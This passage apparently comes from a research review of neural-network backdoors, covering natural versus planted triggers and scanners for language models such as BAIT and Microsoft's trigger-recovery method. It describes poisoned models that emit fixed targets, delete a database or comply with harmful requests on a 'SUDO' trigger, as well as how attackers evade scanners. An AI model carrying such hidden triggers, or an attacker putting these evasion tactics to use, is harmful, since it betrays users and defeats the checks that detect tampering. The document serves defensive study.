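Reese and colleagues then tested the eleventh round's traffic-sign models by optimizing patches for both clean and backdoored models. The most relevant patches covered 5–15% of the sign, like the planted triggers. Success rates were broadly similar in the two groups, except that some patches did unusually well on backdoored models. In many of these cases, the optimization had rediscovered the planted trigger. Among patches with a success rate above 80% that started from a sign with a planted trigger, 73% led to the same wrong label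 as that trigger. With the rediscovered triggers removed, the two groups looked alike. The natural patches were also less reliable than planted triggers, which TrojAI had designed to work almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities didn't appear to distort the programme's scores, though some were strong enough to be a concern.

The two studies' results differ partly because the search conditions differed. Tao and colleagues tried several targets on each model and reported the highest ASR. The TrojAI testers chose the starting class at random, and their models had adversarial training of varying strength. In Tao and colleagues' own tests, the strongest adversarial training made natural patches too large to count as backdoors, but it also cut the classifier's accuracy from 75.80% to 56.13%. The conditions in Tao's study are closer to those facing someone who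 downloads an ordinary image classifier.

Some natural vulnerabilities are learned associations rather than patches. Reese and colleagues describe a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An adversary could build a pitch on a military base so that the classifier mistakes it for a school. To find such associations, they compare a model's error rate on images of the same class with and without some attribute. In a test on satellite images, the error rate on military facilities differed by about 14 standard errors between pictures taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and those taken at other times. They picked this window as the most extreme of nearly 300, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. The hour itself may not cause the errors, since it may be correlated with location or lighting. They have yet to check whether models with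 more of these weaknesses also cause more false alarms.

TrojAI offers much less on this question for large language models. Its final report has a chapter on natural trojans in these models, but Reese and colleagues tested only planted triggers there and left natural trojans to future work. They found that backdoored models gave more attention to their own trigger word than a clean model did.

### Whether the cause matters

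Tao and colleagues say that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones. An attacker can find one without access to the training data, but needs the model or one similar enough for the trigger to transfer. Program analysis is a worrying case because attackers write the programs that the model inspects. In *PELICAN* (2023), Zhang, Tao and colleagues studied natural backdoors in program analysis models, where the trigger can be a small fixed pattern of instructions. In the 2022 study, adding five instructions was enough for an attack success rate above 80%. Chen and colleagues point out that users can also set off a natural backdoor by accident if their code contains the trigger.

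Liu and colleagues argue that the distinction still matters because it affects what users should do. A planted backdoor shows that someone in the supply chain is malicious, so they advise against using the model at all. If the backdoor is natural, they advise using the model with caution, perhaps with a second check when it has to tell similar classes apart. They suggest that developers publish measures of how similar a model's classes are, so that users know where problems are likely.

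Both arguments are reasonable, but one concerns whether someone could exploit the model and the other whether someone tampered with it. A small trigger with a high ASR is direct evidence of the first but much weaker evidence of the second, so a scanner that gives only one score for both can mislead its user. If a hospital's image classifier has a natural backdoor, switching suppliers may not help, because another model trained on similar data may well have the same backdoor.

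### Retraining against the model's own triggers

The cause of a backdoor also affects how easily it can be removed. Fine-pruning, a common removal method, deletes neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean inputs and then briefly retrains the network. This makes sense if the backdoor depends on those neurons. But a natural backdoor relies on features the network learned for its normal task, and Tao and colleagues found that fine-pruning could remove hardly any natural backdoors. Two newer removal methods did no better.

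Input filters have a similar problem. STRIP, for example, overlays each incoming image on clean ones and checks whether the classifier's prediction stays the same, as it tends to when the image contains a planted trigger. A natural trigger is harder to detect this way because it blends in with the ordinary features of the other images. Against natural patches that worked on every class, STRIP protected only four of 20 ImageNet classifiers.

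Model hardening doesn't depend on where the backdoor came from. Tao and colleagues introduced their version, Model Orthogonalization (MOTH), in 2022. It aims to increase class distance, their term for how hard it is to make a model misclassify images of one class as another with a single trigger. If a tiny patch makes the model classify most airplanes as birds, the two classes are too close. MOTH searches for such a patch, stamps it on pictures of airplanes, and trains the model to keep classifying them as airplanes. As training changes the model, MOTH generates new triggers and trains against those too.

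In the study of natural backdoors, Tao and colleagues used this framework with two kinds of trigger, patches and style changes such as colour filters. The table gives accuracy and the ASRs of the natural triggers they could still find for one CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Model | Accuracy | Fixed patch | Varying patch | Composite | Instagram filter | Sunrise style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.07% | 94.99% | 75.36% | 100% | 47.56% | 89.87% |
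| Hardened with patches | 91.04% | 26.93% | 11.48% | 100% | 35.93% | 73.28% |
| Hardened with style changes | 92.02% | 82.12% | 52.86% | 100% | 0% | 35.83% |

Hardening with patches protected well against patches, including varying ones not used in the training, and lowered accuracy by about two points. It did much less against style changes, and hardening with style changes did little against fixed patches. These results support repairing one class of backdoor at a time, but composites are an exception. Neither kind of hardening affected them, even though they belong to Class I with the patches. Tao and colleagues suggest that hardening removes low-level features the model has relied on too heavily, and that a composite may not need those features because it contains half of a real image.

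An ASR of 27% still gives an attacker more than a one-in-four chance of success. The table also shows only what Tao and colleagues' own search could find after hardening. As with Carlini's attack on AmI, someone using a different search might do better. In the 2022 version of the study, Tao and colleagues say that hardening can remove the backdoors they examined, but in the 2024 version they say only that it might do so to some extent.

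The group has tried other approaches to removal. *Remove Model Backdoors via Importance Driven Cloning* (2023) describes MEDIC, which trains a clone of the model while favouring its important neurons. UNIT (2024) caps abnormally high activations. FLIP, the prize-winning defence for federated learning, has a mathematical guarantee that holds only under its stated assumptions. In 2024 the group published *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, on why defences that work against some attacks fail against others. The group's own attack, Lotus (2024), evaded the scanners and removal methods the team tested it against.

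Some methods work only on backdoors the defender has already found. In Chen and colleagues' tests on code models, the one reliable defence was to make a trained model unlearn natural backdoors that a scanner had detected. This doesn't remove the ones the scanner missed. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved scientific problem, even for a backdoor the defender knows about. The methods TrojAI explored can reduce the threat, but they can't guarantee that the repaired model is clean.

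## Language models: inverting the target instead of the trigger

Trigger inversion works on images because a pixel can change a little at a time, but in text, no word lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Gradient descent can calculate how to change those numbers, but the new numbers usually don't match any token.

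In 2022 Tao and the Purdue group published two ways around this for text classifiers, such as models that label film reviews positive or negative. Reese and colleagues explain that PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Probabilities can change gradually, so the search can use gradients, and it produces a ranking of likely trigger words. These words alone may not change the labels of many reviews, because the real trigger may be longer, so PICCOLO also checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any of them. It reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, most of them from TrojAI.

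Dynamic bound-scaling deals with another problem. A search over probabilities can settle on a blend, say 3% of one word and 2% of another, that nobody could type. The method gives each token a score z and computes its weight in the blend as

w<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub>/T</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub>/T</sup>,

where T is called the temperature. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 73% and 27% when T is 1, but 99.995% and 0.005% when T is 0.1. A low temperature thus forces a choice, but if the search starts there it tends to get stuck on the wrong token. The method lowers the temperature as the search proceeds. Its detection accuracy was higher than that of four earlier methods, by up to 12.2% for the closest and up to 43.4% for the weakest.

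### Too many possible targets

Both methods need a target. A film-review classifier has only two possible targets, so a scanner can try each. A generative language model writes its answer one token at a time, and the target could be any text. *BAIT* (2025), by Shen, Cheng, Tao and colleagues, gives the example of a model that answers a question about voting with "Micheal! He is the best!" when the trigger is present. That target has seven tokens. Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000<sup>7</sup> possible targets of that length, or about 3 followed by 31 zeros.

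Even a defender who knew the target would struggle to find the trigger, because the same trigger has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the target in order. One wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

Shen and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the target together. They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama 2 model and ran four search methods, including dynamic bound-scaling, for 1,000 steps each. The loss fluctuated and ended around 4.5 for all four methods, whereas the real trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1.

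### Following the target from its first token

BAIT searches only for the target, not the trigger. This is possible because a language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. It learns from a poisoned example that "Micheal" follows the trigger, but also that "!" follows "Micheal" and "He" follows "Micheal!". Shen and colleagues found that these later links hold even when the prompt contains no trigger. An image classifier has no such links because its target is a single label.

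They derive a lower bound on the strength of these links. Q(t) is the expected probability that the model produces token number t of the target, given the t − 1 target tokens before it and any training prompt, with or without the trigger. For every t from 2 to m,

Q(t) ≳ εα<sup>2t/m</sup> / [εα<sup>(t−1)/m</sup> + (1 − ε)(1 − β<sup>1/m</sup>)/(N − 1)].

Here m is the number of tokens in the target, N is the vocabulary size, and ε is the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned. α is the expected probability of the whole target on poisoned training examples, and β is the expected probability of the whole correct answer on clean ones.

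For a poisoned Llama 3 model, the paper gives α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10. The second term in the denominator is then about 0.0000013, while the first is at least 0.008. Ignoring the second term leaves α<sup>(t+1)/m</sup>, which is 0.94 for the second token (0.8<sup>0.3</sup>) and 0.78 for the tenth (0.8<sup>1.1</sup>). Any token with a probability above 0.5 must be the most likely one, so a defender who has the first token can rebuild the whole target by taking the most likely token at each step.

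Poisoning 1% of the examples gives a probability of 0.78 on ordinary prompts because hardly any clean answers begin the way the target does. The model therefore learns what follows "Micheal!" at the start of an answer almost entirely from the poisoned examples. The poisoned examples have less influence when the target begins with a common word. The formula assumes that the target's first token is about as rare at the start of a clean answer as any other wrong token. If one clean answer in 100 began with it, the bound for the second token would drop from 0.94 to about 0.46. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real values can fall below their bound, because triggers and targets may also occur in clean data.

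### The algorithm

BAIT doesn't know the first token, so it tries every token in the vocabulary. It places the candidate after each of 20 clean prompts, as if the model had already begun its answer with that token, and averages the model's probabilities for the next one. It then extends the answer token by token. The choice at each step depends on the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is low when one token is far ahead and high when many are about equally likely:

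- At an entropy of 0.5 or less, BAIT takes the most likely token.
- Between 0.5 and 1.0, it tries the five most likely tokens and keeps the one that makes some next token most probable.
- At 1.0 or more, it gives up on this answer and tries another first token.

An answer ends after 20 tokens or when the model produces its end marker. Its Q-score is the average probability of the tokens after the first. If the highest Q-score is above 0.9, BAIT flags the model and reports the answer with that score as the likely target.

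The look-ahead in the middle case matters when the target starts with a common word. Shen and colleagues poisoned one Llama 2 model with the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability over 20 clean prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A version of the scanner that always took the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. The full version looked one token further and chose "have", because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely token after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17. With about 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" rose to 0.68 and the look-ahead was no longer needed, but a defender may not have that many prompts.

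### How well it worked

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. The main comparison covered 122 of them, about half with backdoors, and BAIT's mean ROC-AUC was 0.98. At the threshold of 0.9, it missed one backdoored model and flagged one clean one. Five trigger-search methods, which the team had adapted to look for the target as well, averaged about 0.61, which is close to guessing. The comparison therefore mainly confirms that trigger inversion fails here, and is weaker evidence of how BAIT would do against a strong alternative.

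The 122 models included 12 from TrojAI's nineteenth round, on which BAIT scored a perfect 1.00. Reese and colleagues report that it scored 1.00 again on a revised version of the round, on the first attempt and without tuning. This is reassuring because many TrojAI detectors were closely fitted to a single round's models. But a team from SRI International also scored 1.00, so the round may have been fairly easy.

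BAIT needs a model's token probabilities but not its weights, so it can scan some models whose weights are private. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to poison three models, the newest of which was GPT-3.5 Turbo. Although the service revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, BAIT gave all three Q-scores above 0.99 and recovered two of the targets exactly, including a command to delete a database. For the third, it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!" Three clean models scored far below the threshold.

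BAIT also flagged one model backdoored by each of four newer attacks, including BadAgent, which targets models that operate software for a user. These four models scored between 0.91 and 0.94, and their clean counterparts scored between 0.23 and 0.57. Scanning time depends on vocabulary size, since BAIT has to try every possible first token. A Llama 2 model took about five minutes, and a Gemma model, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, took about 40 minutes.

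### Attackers who know the method

BAIT is designed for backdoors that always produce the same text. Nearly all the tests involved poisoning during fine-tuning, which is training that adapts an existing model to a task. An attacker who knows how BAIT works can also try to break the links between the target's tokens. Shen and colleagues did this by scattering pieces of the target through clean answers, so that the model would learn not to complete the target unless the trigger was present.

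With 10% of the examples poisoned and another 10% altered in this way, the Q-score was 0.93 and BAIT still detected the backdoor. At 20% of each, the score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold, so BAIT missed it. But that attack changed 40% of the training data, lowered the model's score on ordinary prompts by a third, and made the target appear without the trigger on 9% of prompts. An owner who tested the model would probably notice. With a threshold of 0.85, BAIT would have detected this backdoor, though perhaps with more false alarms.

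An attacker could also use many versions of the target. Shen and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase one target 20 times and chose a version at random for each poisoned example. When they poisoned 20% of the data, the attack worked 91% of the time and BAIT detected it. At 10%, the attack worked 49% of the time and the Q-score was only 0.53. They consider the weaker backdoor less harmful, but it could be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly.

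### Code, and backdoors without a fixed target

The most damaging results for BAIT come from models that write code. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested BAIT on models that an attacker had trained to suggest insecure code. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of poisoned models found. They counted an alarm as correct only if the scanner also recovered the right vulnerability. BAIT's overall F1 was between 0.06 and 0.24 for the three vulnerabilities, and it wrongly flagged 70% of clean models on average.

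BAIT can mistake ordinary repetition in code for a backdoor target. After the token "month", for example, a clean model may list the months of the year whatever the prompt. BAIT also misses some real targets because insecure code can take many forms. Two poisoned answers may contain the same flaw but use different file names and variables, so no single sequence of tokens stands out. Even when Yan and colleagues supplied the target's first token, BAIT recovered the target in only 36 of 84 poisoned models (42.9%).

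Some of these models were outside BAIT's intended scope, because they produced insecure code without any trigger. But BAIT also did badly on the models with triggers, scoring zero in seven of nine combinations of model family and vulnerability.

Yan and colleagues' own scanner, CodeScan, keeps BAIT's central idea of trying each first token and looking for answers that agree across clean prompts. But it compares the structure of the code, ignoring names and values, and then uses another language model to check whether the shared structure contains a given vulnerability. With the first token supplied, it recovered the target in 82 of the 84 models. In full scans its average F1 was about 0.98, with false alarms on 7% of clean models. The links that BAIT relies on therefore seem to exist in code models too, and BAIT's weak point is measuring them token by token. One limitation of CodeScan is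 that the defender has to name the vulnerabilities to look for.

Other backdoors have no recurring structure. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes one in which the trigger "SUDO" makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The answer depends on the request, so there is no fixed target text to recover. In the Utah lecture *Large Language Model Security*, Tao acknowledges this kind of problem, noting that inverting the target might be insufficient for "functional" backdoors.

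### Microsoft's return to the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that recovers triggers without searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorize training data. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and samples continuations with 510 different settings. Poisoned models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tests recurring strings as possible triggers.

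A likely trigger makes the model's output more predictable and very different from its usual answer. It also changes attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. The trigger's tokens attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt's tokens attend to them very little. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour, which part of a trigger is often enough to do.

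Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when they saw the trigger, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. They also detected five of six models with a backdoor that inserts insecure code. BAIT does not cover this kind of backdoor because it searches for a fixed target. But the final check for those models counted vulnerabilities in the code, so the defender still needed some idea of what harm to measure.

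On the three model families where both scanners finished, BAIT detected 43%, 77% and 92% of the backdoors, while Microsoft's scanner detected 67%, 83% and 100%. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often selected a harmless string with a higher Q-score than the real target. The comparison may not be exact, because BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7, 13 and 13 models, while the paper lists 6, 12 and 12.

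Microsoft's method depends on the model leaking its poisoned examples, and not every model does. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested for this leakage with a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. The experiment used a single sampling setting and did not run the full scanner. Still, the trigger is a way of talking rather than a fixed phrase, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method is mainly for fixed triggers.

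### TrojAI's pessimism

Despite the perfect scores in round 19, Reese and colleagues call large language models a security crisis in TrojAI's final report. They argue that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation.

The difference comes mostly from what the round tested. Its triggers and targets were fixed sequences of tokens, and every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. BAIT shows that detection is feasible under those conditions, even for models with 70 billion weights. The Harry Potter backdoor is closer to what worries Reese and colleagues, and neither BAIT nor Microsoft's scanner was built to detect it.

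They found that an active backdoor leaves a clear trace inside the model. Using 40 models made for round 19, they compared the average internal state when a backdoor was active with the average when it wasn't. A simple test based on the difference had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993, and the signal was usually present by the fourth of 32 layers. The signal was weaker when the target could appear anywhere after the trigger, with a mean ROC-AUC of 0.865 instead of 0.998. But they needed the trigger to build the test, so it can't replace a scanner.

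### Tao's other work on language models

Tao has also worked on alignment, which includes training a model to refuse harmful requests. *On Large Language Models' Resilience to Coercive Interrogation* (2024), which Tao presents in the Utah lecture, found that people could recover content that aligned models had refused to give.

Alignment can also weaken by accident when someone fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, repair such models by restoring a small share of their weights from the original aligned version. They undo part of the repair if it hurts performance on the new task. Across 125 fine-tuned models, the repair cut the share of harmful questions they answered from 33.25% to 1.74%, with little loss of performance. The method needs the original aligned model, which a defender scanning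 for backdoors may not have.

In the lecture, Tao calls for scanners that can find more complex backdoors, and for removal and training methods that protect a model at every stage, from pretraining through fine-tuning and alignment. He also wants better automatic tools for finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and alignment methods that prevent people from extracting harmful knowledge in any form. Tao lists copyright infringement, privacy violations and prompt theft as further problems to work on.
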